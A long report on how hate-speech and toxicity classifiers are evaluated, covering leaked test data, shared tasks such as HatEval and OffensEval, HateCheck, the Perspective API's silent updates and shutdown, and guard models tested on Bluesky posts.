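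Gröndahl and colleagues also tried the public Badjatiya code and could not reproduce the reported result. The neural network alone scored better than the full two-stage method, so they used the network alone. Arango and colleagues reproduced the result by learning the embeddings from the entire dataset, including the test set, as the original experiment had done. Gröndahl and colleagues may have trained both stages on the training set only, which would have removed the leak without revealing it.

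The author problem was discovered because Waseem and Hovy had released tweet identifiers, which let other teams look up who wrote each tweet. Releasing identifiers also made the dataset decay, but releasing only the text would have hidden the two dominant accounts. The Davidson team had published only text and labels, but privately gave Arango and colleagues the author information on request. The HatEval organisers declined to share theirs, citing privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language rather than users. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a few accounts dominate HatEval too. Replacing usernames with numbered pseudonyms would allow the check while revealing much less about the users.

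Wiegand and colleagues add that they could trace the football words to Waseem and Hovy's search terms only because the two had documented their sampling carefully. The dataset's poor reputation thus comes partly from this documentation, and less well documented collections may have similar faults that nobody has been able to find.

Available datasets can still be flawed, and a flaw in a popular one affects every study that uses it. Arango and colleagues tested their classifiers on HatEval. *Self-Train, Then Buy* reports an earlier finding that HatEval tweets with certain hashtags or terms are labeled hate speech at different rates in the official training and test sets. A classifier that correctly learned those associations from the training tweets would misclassify some of the test tweets.

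## Competitions and test suites that gave everyone the same examples

A shared task is the most direct way to test many classifiers on the same examples. All 74 teams that entered the 2019 HatEval shared task faced the same test tweets, so any flaws in those tweets were the same for every team.

### How a shared task works

The organisers collect and label the data and release part of it for training. Some months later they publish the test posts without their labels. Each team sends back its classifier's predictions by a deadline, and the organisers score every entry with the same measure.

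HatEval was the fifth task in that year's SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. According to the competition website, CodaLab's *SemEval 2019 Task 5*, teams received the training tweets on 17 September 2018 and the test tweets on 10 January 2019. They could submit as often as they liked while developing a classifier, but only twice after the test tweets were released.

These rules stop a team from training on the hidden test labels, trying fifty thresholds on the test set, or picking the version of F1 that suits it. They do not require teams to train on the same data. Some OffensEval teams added tweets from other collections, so the competition's ranking compares whole systems, including any extra data, and not just learning methods.

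### Results from three competitions

In *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task*, Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer describe a competition on offensive German tweets. In *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) report on HatEval, which had an English and a Spanish part. In *SemEval-2019 Task 6*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) report on OffensEval, for which they created the OLID dataset. The table gives macro F1 scores for each competition's main task, on a scale of 0 to 100. The trained baseline is a support vector machine, a standard method that predates today's neural networks.

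| Competition | Test tweets | Abusive share | Entries | Best | Median | Trained baseline | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval 2018, German | 3,532 | 34% | 51 | 76.8 | 69.2 | none | 39.8 |
| HatEval 2019, English | 2,971 | 42% | 69 | 65.1 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 36.7 |
| HatEval 2019, Spanish | 1,600 | 41% | 39 | 73.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 37.0 |
| OffensEval 2019, English | 860 | 28% | 104 | 82.9 | about 73 | 69.0 | 42 |

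Nearly 800 teams signed up for OffensEval and 115 submitted results, 104 of them in the main task. Seven of the top ten used BERT. The organisers entered their own convolutional neural network as a reference point, and it scored 80.0, higher than 95 of the 104 teams. If those 95 teams had each published a study on their own data, readers could not have known that a ready-made network would have beaten them.

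In HatEval's English task, about half the entries beat the support vector machine, but at least three-quarters scored lower than tossing a coin for each tweet, which would have scored about 50. A harder HatEval task asked for three labels per tweet and counted a tweet as correct only if all three were right. On the English tweets, no team beat the 58% scored by calling every tweet harmless.

In 2017, Schmidt and Wiegand looked for a comparison of learning methods and did not find one. The competitions supplied it, and the best method differed between datasets. BERT won OffensEval. The GermEval winner used no neural network and reported that adding one did not help. Support vector machines came first in both HatEval languages, although the English winner used sentence embeddings from a neural network as input. That winner, a team called Fermi, came 87th in OffensEval's main task. Its two systems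 may have differed, but first place on one test set is clearly weak evidence of how well a team will do on another.

Small score differences in these rankings are weak evidence that one system is better than another. OffensEval's winner led by 1.4 points, which on 860 tweets would be about 12 more correct answers if the scores were accuracies. By McNemar's test, a lead of 12 is significant only if there are at most 37 tweets that one system got right and the other got wrong, and two independently built systems would probably differ on more. The last-placed team scored 17.1, far below what random guessing would score. Swapping the two labels of a classifier that scores about 80 gives roughly that number, so the team may have submitted its answers with the labels swapped.

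The choice of formula also affected the ranking. GermEval's published figures match the version of macro F1 that averages precision and recall across the two classes before combining them. If the organisers had averaged the two classes' F1 scores instead, the fourth-placed run would have come second. They scored all 51 runs with the same formula, so the ranking was consistent, but GermEval scores are not quite on the same scale as those from a competition that averages F1 scores.

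### What HatEval's hidden labels revealed

Basile and colleagues do not give scores on the development data, but several teams do. Perelló, Tomás and colleagues (2019), in *UA at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, built a support vector machine that scored 72.0 on the English development tweets and 48.1 on the hidden test. In a study of their own, outside the competition, they would probably have published the 72.0. They report that the English gap affected most of the teams. In Spanish, the same approach went from 77.9 to 72.2. *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* reports about 81 on the training data and 36 on the official test, which is about what flagging nothing would score.

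The development scores also did not predict which version would do best on the test. Among the versions that Perelló and colleagues tried in English, one that used only word embeddings scored lowest on the development tweets, at 60.1, and highest on the test, at 56.9. It would have ranked third in the competition, but they had submitted a different one.

The winner's own figures seem to show an even sharper reversal, but one of them is suspicious. *Fermi at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Indurthi, Syed and colleagues, 2019) lists a development score of 41.5 for the combination that won with 65, and 71.2 for the team's best system on the development data. The 41.5 comes with an accuracy of 57.1%. A program that called every tweet harmless would get exactly these two numbers if 57.1% of the tweets were harmless and the F1 score were weighted by class size. The classifier behind the 41.5 probably flagged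 nothing, in which case the submitted version must have been different.

English scores may have fallen so far partly because the test tweets shared less vocabulary with the training tweets. Perelló and colleagues found that 54.8% of the vocabulary in the test tweets also occurred in the training tweets, compared with 64.8% for the development tweets, so a classifier that relied on particular words would recognise fewer of them in the test. The training and test tweets also came from different sources. Most of the training tweets about women were from an earlier collection, made for two competitions on misogyny, and 65% of the hateful ones targeted an individual, compared with 81% in the test set. The three best English systems all gave the same wrong label to 569 test tweets. Of these, 507 were harmless tweets that they flagged, including an affectionate one about the writer's mother that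 contained a swear word.

The fall therefore reflects both overly optimistic development scores and an unusually large difference between the two sets of tweets. The six-point fall in Spanish is probably closer to normal, as are the results in *MKJ at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), which come from a competition on detecting polarised posts rather than abuse. Across 15 languages, the change from the best development score to the official test score ranged from a gain of 4.1 points in Khmer to a loss of 8.5 in Hindi, and five languages lost more than six points. Some loss is expected when a team picks its highest development score out of many attempts.

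Hidden labels cannot stop a classifier from learning shortcuts that are present in both the training and the test data. The GermEval organisers addressed these shortcuts when they built the dataset. They took tweets from about 100 users and put each user's tweets entirely in either the training set or the test set. They found that scores would have been about seven points higher without this rule. They also noticed that the words for "refugees" and the names of politicians such as Merkel appeared almost only in offensive tweets, so they added other tweets containing those words.

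In 2018, GermEval's best score was far below those that Badjatiya, Agrawal and their co-workers had reported on English tweets. Wiegand and colleagues suggested that German grammar and their own care in removing biases might explain the gap. A year later, Arango and colleagues traced much of the English advantage to the two leaks of test data into training.

### Disagreement and definitions

A common test set needs one label per post, but people often disagree about the label. For OLID, two crowd workers labelled each tweet, a third joined when they differed, and the majority decided. A tweet that one of the three workers considered harmless therefore counts as much as one on which everybody agreed. Critics object that a classifier can lose points for giving the label that a reasonable minority chose.

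GermEval's three organisers all labelled the same 300 tweets and reached a kappa of 0.66 on the 240 that remained after they removed unsuitable ones. If a third of those were offensive, as in the full dataset, they agreed on about 85% of them. One organiser's labels, scored against another's, would then get a macro F1 of about 83. The winning entry scored 76.8, which is about 6 points below that and 23 below a perfect score.

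Researchers can publish every annotator's label along with the majority label, as Wulczyn and colleagues did. Others can then score a classifier against each annotator, or report its results on unanimous and contested posts separately. However, the ten people who label one post could have labelled ten different posts instead. In GermEval, by contrast, only one organiser labelled each tweet outside the shared sample.

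A popular test set also makes its creators' definition the standard one. OffensEval and GermEval count swearing as offensive even when it has no target, while HatEval counts only hatred of women or immigrants. Of the 240 offensive tweets in OLID's test set, 27 are untargeted swearing. A classifier built for a site that allows swearing would, by design, leave all 27 unflagged and lose 11 points of recall.

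OLID's labels are a partial remedy because they have three levels. They record whether a tweet is offensive, whether it has a target, and whether that target is an individual, a group or something else. A researcher interested in hate speech can look only at insults to groups, but the test set has just 78 of these, so each one the classifier misses lowers recall by 1.3 points. The organisers call the test portion small. For other harms, using another test set makes more sense than dividing this one further.

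### HateCheck

A score on any of these sets shows how often a classifier is wrong but not what it gets wrong. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers check one ability at a time with examples written for the purpose. To find out which abilities matter, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems punish people who quote hateful remarks in order to condemn them.

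HateCheck has 29 tests, 18 with hateful cases and 11 with harmless ones that resemble them. Röttger and colleagues made most of the cases from templates, filling a gap with the name of each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five trained annotators then checked each of the 3,901 cases. The researchers removed the 22 on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all others made from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

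Two BERT classifiers, one trained on Davidson's tweets and the other on Founta's, had almost the same macro F1 on held-out tweets from their own datasets, 70.8 and 70.3. The table shows the share of cases that each labelled correctly in seven of the tests.

| What the cases contain | Correct label | Cases | Trained on Davidson | Trained on Founta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing that is not hateful | not hateful | 100 | 99% | 100% |
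| Direct threats against a group | hateful | 133 | 87% | 76% |
| Slurs used as insults | hateful | 144 | 60% | 41% |
| Slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself | not hateful | 81 | 40% | 33% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | not hateful | 126 | 21% | 59% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that nobody in a group deserves to die | not hateful | 133 | 13% | 12% |
| Replies that quote hate in order to condemn it | not hateful | 173 | 27% | 33% |

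Both classifiers handled swearing well but flagged most statements defending a targeted group. The classifier trained on Davidson's tweets also flagged four in five neutral statements that merely named a group, twice as many as the other classifier. Their F1 scores had not shown this difference. The Davidson-trained classifier got 35% of the template cases about women right, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups, although the sentences were otherwise identical. Since both classifiers use the same design, the differences between them are probably due to the training data.

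HateCheck's overall accuracy is much less informative than its results on individual tests. The two classifiers scored 63% and 60% overall, but 69% of the cases are hateful, so flagging everything would have scored 69%.

Röttger and colleagues recommend HateCheck as a supplement to test sets of real posts, because passing one of its tests shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. Its cases average nine words, come without any surrounding conversation, and leave out humour because the interviewees and the literature did not agree on when it is hateful. The near-perfect agreement among the annotators (a kappa of 0.93) partly reflects this selection of cases.

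HateCheck treats abuse of individuals, and of groups such as professions, as not hateful, and 127 of its cases are of this kind. Many of these would count as offensive under OffensEval's rules, so a classifier that correctly detects abuse in general would fail those tests.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Researchers soon used it on chatbots. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) counts 36,582 cases in the suite but describes 34 abilities rather than 27. Even when a suite is shared, papers need to describe exactly what was run.

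### Pooling

HateCheck avoids keyword searches by having people write the examples. Rahman and colleagues tried to avoid them while using real tweets, with a method from search-engine evaluation. Evaluators can't read millions of documents to find every one that answers a query, so they run many search engines, pool the documents that each engine ranks highly, and have people judge the pool. TREC, the evaluation programme of the US standards agency NIST, has worked this way for nearly 30 years.

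Rahman and colleagues started with a large random sample of tweets. They trained five kinds of classifier on five existing datasets and scored every tweet with each one. Any tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold went into a pool. They drew tweets from the pool at random because taking the highest-scoring ones gave too narrow a range of hate. Three crowd workers labelled each of 4,999 tweets. The project, including 4,668 pilot tweets, cost about $5,000.

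Of the tweets they kept, 14.1% were hateful, compared with less than 3% on Twitter in general by an estimate they cite. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from published lists, 14.6 did not. The figure was 10.4 for Founta's collection, which combines random sampling and keywords. It is zero for a pure keyword search, because every tweet found that way contains a listed word. The tweets also come from a far more varied group of users than Waseem and Hovy's, with no user contributing more than 15.

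Pooling still depends on the older datasets. If none of the classifiers recognises some form of hate, tweets containing it never reach the annotators. The harmless tweets in the pool were also each flagged by at least one classifier, so a false-positive rate measured on them will probably be higher than on ordinary tweets.

As an alternative, Rahman and colleagues tested active learning, in which a classifier starts from a few labelled examples, picks the tweet it rates most likely to be hateful for a person to label, and is updated with each new label. In a simulation on the pooled tweets, this method found about 80% of the hateful ones after half the set had been labelled. Active learning needs no older datasets, which makes it useful for languages that have none, but they had not yet tried it on the full random sample.

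### Reuse, ageing and current scores

Organisers can hide the test labels only until the competition ends. OLID has been public since 2019, and students at Imperial College London and the University of Leeds have held their own competitions on it. Anyone can now try many versions of a classifier on the 860 test tweets and report the best. If someone tried 50 versions, each with a true accuracy of 85% and with unrelated errors, the best would score about 2.7 points above its true accuracy by luck. Versions of one classifier share most of their errors, so the gain from luck is smaller in practice, but the winner's lead in 2019 was only 1.4 points. Public test posts can also end up in a language model's training text.

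Even the original entries may overfit to one dataset. The GermEval organisers wrote that they could not tell how much the top systems had overfit, and suggested adding test data from other sources.

Test sets also go out of date as people argue about new subjects in new words. HateCheck is static, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot measure how well classifiers handle changes in language. There is little direct evidence of how quickly test sets go out of date. Yahoo's retrained classifier scored about five points higher than the older one by the end of a year, and part of the drop in English scores on HatEval may come from the different dates of its tweets.

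Organisers have responded with new editions. OffensEval returned in 2020 with five languages and larger test sets. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) reports that 528 teams signed up and 145 submitted results. GermEval's second edition, described in *Overview of GermEval Task 2, 2019 shared task*, kept both original tasks and added one that separates explicit from implicit offence, which the 2018 systems had mostly missed. Scores from a new edition can't be compared directly with older ones, though, since a rise from one year to the next could come from easier tweets. Organisers could make them comparable by running the previous winner on the new test set.

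The 2019 sets are still available. The *HatEval* organisers offer their data on Hugging Face for non-commercial use. Ren and colleagues reported a score of 79.5 on OLID in 2026, a little below the 82.9 that won OffensEval seven years earlier. Their model, multilingual BERT, is about as old as the dataset, so the score is a poor guide to how well the strongest current models can do on OLID's 860 test tweets.

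## The Perspective API: toxicity scores that cannot be reproduced

The Perspective API, the best-known toxicity classifier, is available only over the internet, so nobody outside Google has ever been able to download the model and repeat a test on it. Anyone can still do this with the multilingual BERT model that Ren and colleagues ran on OLID. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 and is closing it at the end of 2026.

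### A moderation tool that became a measuring instrument

Publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media used Perspective to moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 research papers that use or study the service. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers. Another 140 relied on its scores as measurements rather than testing it: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to filter the text on which language models train. The remaining 18 were critiques.

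Researchers had good reasons to use Perspective: it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Jigsaw also published more about its models, including their biases, than most companies do. On the HateDay tweets, Perspective detected hate speech better than academic classifiers, though all of them did poorly. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) report in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that it had a macro F1 of 52.0 on HatEval's English test tweets without any training on that dataset, which would have beaten at least three-quarters of the competition's entries.

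Perspective also gave a common scale to researchers who would otherwise have built their own classifiers. A study of political incivility and a test of a chatbot could both report Perspective scores, although researchers still had to agree on how to interpret them. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of language models, counts text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of gaming communities, used the thresholds that gave the best F1 on its own labelled data, 0.28 for Weibo posts and 0.20 for Reddit posts.

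Even the meaning of a single score is uncertain. The documentation quoted on GitHub calls it a probability, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If the scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic. On a site where 10% of comments are toxic, the odds fall to 4 × (10/90), or 0.44 to 1, a probability of about 31%.

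### What outsiders could not see

Researchers can reach Perspective only over the internet, which limits outside checks much as a private dataset does. Lees and colleagues trained its newer model first on a collection that included 4.6 billion unlabelled messages and comments, then on 38 million labelled comments. Both collections are proprietary, as is the main test set, which Jigsaw drew from the service's own traffic and used as its most important measure for comparing models. Perspective's English AUC of 0.974 on that set is therefore as hard to check as Yahoo's scores.

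Outsiders also cannot rule out data leakage. The 4.6 billion texts included comments that clients had sent to the service, which stored them unless the client set the "doNotStore" option. According to Google's description of the interface, users could also submit corrected scores to improve the models. A researcher who sent in a public test set without setting the option may have added those posts to the training text of a later version.

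Hartmann and colleagues found little documentation of who the annotators were. They also report that annotators could label a comment toxic if it was rude *or* likely to make people leave a discussion, although Jigsaw's public definition requires both.

As a result, other researchers could measure Perspective's biases but not explain them. Studies that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. The cause could be the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

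The API's responses carried no version number, so users could not tell which version of the model had produced a score. In December 2021, Jigsaw put its new model into service for ten additional languages and planned to move the older languages, including English, to it over time. Jigsaw ran a mailing list for announcements but said it could not announce every update.

### Rescoring old text

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect of these silent updates by resubmitting old text to the service (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

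RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scoring range. The dataset splits each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. To test a language model, researchers give it the prompts, have it continue them, and score its continuations with Perspective. Perspective's scores therefore determine both which prompts count as toxic and how toxic the model's replies are.

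| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but the counts in the table give 46%. They probably rounded the second count down to 11,000.

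The newer version seems to have been more accurate. It lowered the score of a sentence describing an Indonesian football club from 0.87 to 0.01, and that of one explaining that arthropods are invertebrates from 0.84 to 0.11. Most of the prompts whose scores rose sharply contained swear words, often inside longer invented words. But these are the most extreme cases, and the scores of many other prompts may have dropped from just above 0.5 to just below it.

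Pozzobon and colleagues then examined HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models on many tests, including RealToxicityPrompts. HELM's organisers scored each model's continuations only once, when they added the model. In April 2023, about six months after HELM's release, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of all 37 models. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th to 23rd place, where first place is the least toxic. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models' shares had fallen below its own.

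Apart from text-curie-001, two models moved five places in the ranking and the rest moved three or fewer. The least toxic models stayed near the top. Many models were nearly tied, with those ranked 27th to 32nd after rescoring all between 9.5% and 9.6%. Even with 5,000 continuations per model, a share near 10% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the order within that group meant little. More importantly, a model's score could fall by a sixth in a few months although its text had not changed.

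### Comparing a fresh score with an old one

Researchers who propose a less toxic language model often copy other models' scores from earlier papers and use Perspective to score only their own model's text. If an update to Perspective reduces the number of continuations it flags by a third, a newer model can appear a third less toxic than an older one whose text is equally toxic.

| | Flagged by the old version | Flagged by the new version |
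|---|---|---|
| Older model | 300 | 200 |
| Newer model | 330 | 220 |

The older model's published score is 30%. The newer model's developers use the updated service, get 22%, and report an improvement of eight points. Yet both versions of Perspective flag the newer model's text 10% more often than the older model's. After an update like this one, a new model looks better when compared with an older model's published score unless it is at least 50% more toxic.

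Pozzobon and colleagues found a real case in UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. Its developers had scored their own text in 2022 but taken their rivals' results from a 2021 paper. Rescoring UDDIA's text lowered its expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts) from 33.2% to 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the fall. When they rescored the rivals too, UDDIA looked worse relative to them than in the original paper, and one rival, DAPT, looked better.

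Old scores for the prompts cause a similar error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, using the 2020 labels. When Pozzobon and colleagues replaced those labels with new ones, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially after toxic prompts. This is probably because the old "toxic" group included thousands of harmless sentences, such as the one about the football club, which rarely lead a model to write abuse.

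Studies that use Perspective as a baseline have the same problem. A new moderation classifier that beats Perspective's published 2020 score might score lower than the 2023 version.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore every text they compare, so that all the scores come from the same version of the API. They suggest that benchmarks such as HELM keep a fixed set of texts, score it again whenever they add a model, and rescore all the earlier models if its scores have changed. Both methods require the API to be running and the earlier teams to have released their models' text, which many had not done.

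### The shutdown

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and is not helping users move to another tool. By that timetable, existing users should still have access in early December 2026, and Hartmann and colleagues were still collecting scores on 28 August. Anyone who had not requested access by February could not repeat a published measurement, even while the service was running.

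From January 2027, nobody will be able to rescore old text with Perspective. For many Perspective studies, outsiders will have the comments but no classifier to run on them, whereas the Yahoo studies gave them a method without the comments. If a 2021 paper and a 2024 paper disagree about how toxic a forum is, readers will not be able to tell whether the forum or Perspective changed.

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent 77 public datasets, including HatEval, HateCheck and RealToxicityPrompts, to the Perspective API and published its scores for 5.9 million texts with the date of each request. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and work out how its scores relate to Perspective's. But the archive covers only the 2026 version, so researchers cannot use it to find out what an earlier version would have returned. It also contains identifiers instead of texts,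 and some of the posts may disappear from the platforms that host them.

### Who should run a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools. They list ten requirements, five technical and five about governance. The technical ones include stating exactly what a score measures, reporting performance separately for each language, and keeping citable versions. Under the governance requirements, the tool should be open source and independent of any one company, with public weights, training data and annotation rules. People targeted by abuse should help define it, outside auditors should publish what they find, and several institutions should share the cost so that no single funder can end the project.

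Some developers have used Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to grade the finished model, which is part of the case for independence. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text in a dialect, as studies found for African-American English, the filter removes that text from the training data. The final score cannot show this loss, because Perspective would flag the same harmless text in the model's output.

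One precedent for shared ownership is Dynabench, a platform for testing models that began at Meta and moved in 2022 to MLCommons, a non-profit organisation, instead of closing. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines, and they call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding.

Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate the cost of meeting their requirements, and they have not tested a replacement against them. Some of the requirements also conflict with privacy. A classifier that considers who is speaking to whom needs personal data about both people, and publishing annotators' backgrounds could expose them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much, so the criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors.

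### The available alternatives

Detoxify is the easiest replacement to reproduce. Its weights are public, and its training data come from three public Jigsaw competitions, so a researcher can keep a copy and get the same scores years later. But it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, covers seven languages instead of Perspective's 18, and tends to flag swearing whatever the writer's intention.

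OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories, but the model's weights and training data are not public. Users call the model by the name "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can change which version that name refers to. A study that switched from Perspective to this service would therefore still have scores that cannot be reproduced.

Others are turning to general language models. When a user on the support forum for Discourse, a program for running online communities, asked what to do about the shutdown, Falco (2026) recommended the software's AI features in *Discourse Google Perspective API*. Earlier in the thread, someone who found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate was told to try a newer version. That is sensible advice for a moderator, but a researcher who followed it halfway through a study would change how the study measures toxicity.

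*"You" Is Not Toxic* tests a way to use Jigsaw's definition of toxicity without Jigsaw's classifier. The prompt quotes the definition and asks a language model to rate a comment from 0 to 100. If the gold labels mark *n* comments as toxic, the study flags the *n* highest-rated comments. This avoids choosing a threshold, but a moderator would not know in advance how many comments are toxic.

Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users define abuse in a policy in the prompt. Their weights are public, so researchers can keep a fixed copy, but they cannot tell from the weights who labelled the training examples. Scores from the same copy are still not comparable if two teams give it different policies, and Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers track prompts no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

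## Language-model moderators and the return of separate test sets

The classifiers in most of the studies so far learned one definition of abuse from labelled examples. Guard models and general language models can instead take a definition in ordinary prose as input along with each post. Researchers could therefore compare models under the same definition, but developers still test their models on different examples, under different policies and at different thresholds.

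### How a language model applies a written policy

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a typical procedure. The prompt contains the user's message and a short rule, such as a ban on content that promotes hatred based on race or religion. It then asks whether the message breaks the rule, and the model must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". Software reads the probability of each word and calculates

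score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1, the score is 0.75. To check several rules, the software queries the model about each one separately and keeps the highest score.

Developers differ in how much freedom they give the user. Users can replace Llama Guard's policy, but Meta trained the model on one list of harms. Mistral's Shieldstral, which Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe in a report of the same name, answers any yes-or-no question about a text or image. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning about the policy before it gives a verdict. Because this takes time and computing power, OpenAI uses small classifiers in its own products to pick out the content that needs attention and a reasoning model to review it, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*.

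### What the developers tested on

The table shows which test sets five developers used to evaluate their models as content classifiers. OpenAI Moderation is a set of 1,680 texts from the web, ToxicChat contains messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot, and XSTest contains unsafe prompts and safe ones that look dangerous. The details for gpt-oss-safeguard come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), those for GLiGuard from *GLiGuard* (2026), and those for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 from Singh, Doshi and colleagues' *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026).

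| Test set | ShieldGemma, 2024 | gpt-oss-safeguard, 2025 | GLiGuard, May 2026 | Shieldstral, July 2026 | Nemotron 3.5, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ToxicChat | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Aegis 2.0 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| WildGuardTest | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| XSTest | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF | no | no | yes | yes | no |
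| Other public sets | none | none | none | 7 | 14 |
| In-house sets | 4,500 examples | one, covering several policies | none | one, covering unfamiliar policies | none |

All five developers used public data, a clear improvement on 2017, when most hate-speech datasets were unavailable. But no test set appears in all five reports, and the gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron 3.5 reports have none in common. The overlap is greatest among the newest models. Shieldstral's developers used all eight of GLiGuard's test sets, three of which also appear in Nemotron's report.

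### One test set, several scores

Developers can use the same shared test set and still run different tests. Google describes ToxicChat as a set of 10,000 examples, while Calvi and colleagues tested on 2,853.

Thresholds also vary. Google reports the F1 of its own models at the threshold that gives the best result on each test set. *PAM* (2025), a study of moderation filters, ran the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma at 0.17, a threshold its researchers chose on training data. Calvi and colleagues ran it at 0.5. Different F1 scores for ShieldGemma therefore do not necessarily mean that any of the teams made a mistake.

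Google copied some rivals' scores on the public sets from earlier papers. For OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat, it lists an F1 of 0.254 at the best threshold and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.588. These numbers are incompatible, because if 0.254 were the highest F1 at any threshold, precision could be at most 0.254R / (2R − 0.254) at any recall R above 0.146, and the area under the curve could not exceed about 0.32. The 0.254 must come from a fixed threshold, so the table compares Google's models at their best thresholds with OpenAI's service at one that worked poorly for it.

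The wording of the policy also varies. OpenAI tested its models on the OpenAI Moderation set with its internal safety policies, and on ToxicChat with a short prompt that its staff wrote for that test. Google used the original category definitions for OpenAI Moderation and its own six policies for ToxicChat.

Scores can still agree closely when the test is simple to repeat. OpenAI reports an F1 of 82.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard on its Moderation set, and Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* gives 82.5% from a separate run. But the page lists every dataset's version as "unspecified", so readers cannot tell whether both runs used the same examples.

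### The same guard model on random and moderated posts

The clearest evidence of how much the choice of examples matters comes from the social network Bluesky, whose posts and moderation labels are public. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses four samples of 1,000 Bluesky posts each: random posts, posts Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had labelled.

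The table compares two guard models with the general models that share their origins, as well as with Google's Gemini 3.5 and Bluesky's existing moderation system. Majumdar and colleagues published rates that are consistent with a test on 988 random posts, 24 of them unsafe, and the counts below are calculated from those figures.

| Model and policy | Unsafe random posts caught (of 24) | Harmless random posts flagged (of 964) | F1, random posts | F1, already moderated posts |
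|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 10 | 104 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 12 | 62 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 20 | 46 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 23 | 315 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 21 | 75 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5, Bluesky's policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Bluesky's moderation system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
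| A program that flags everything | 24 | 964 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

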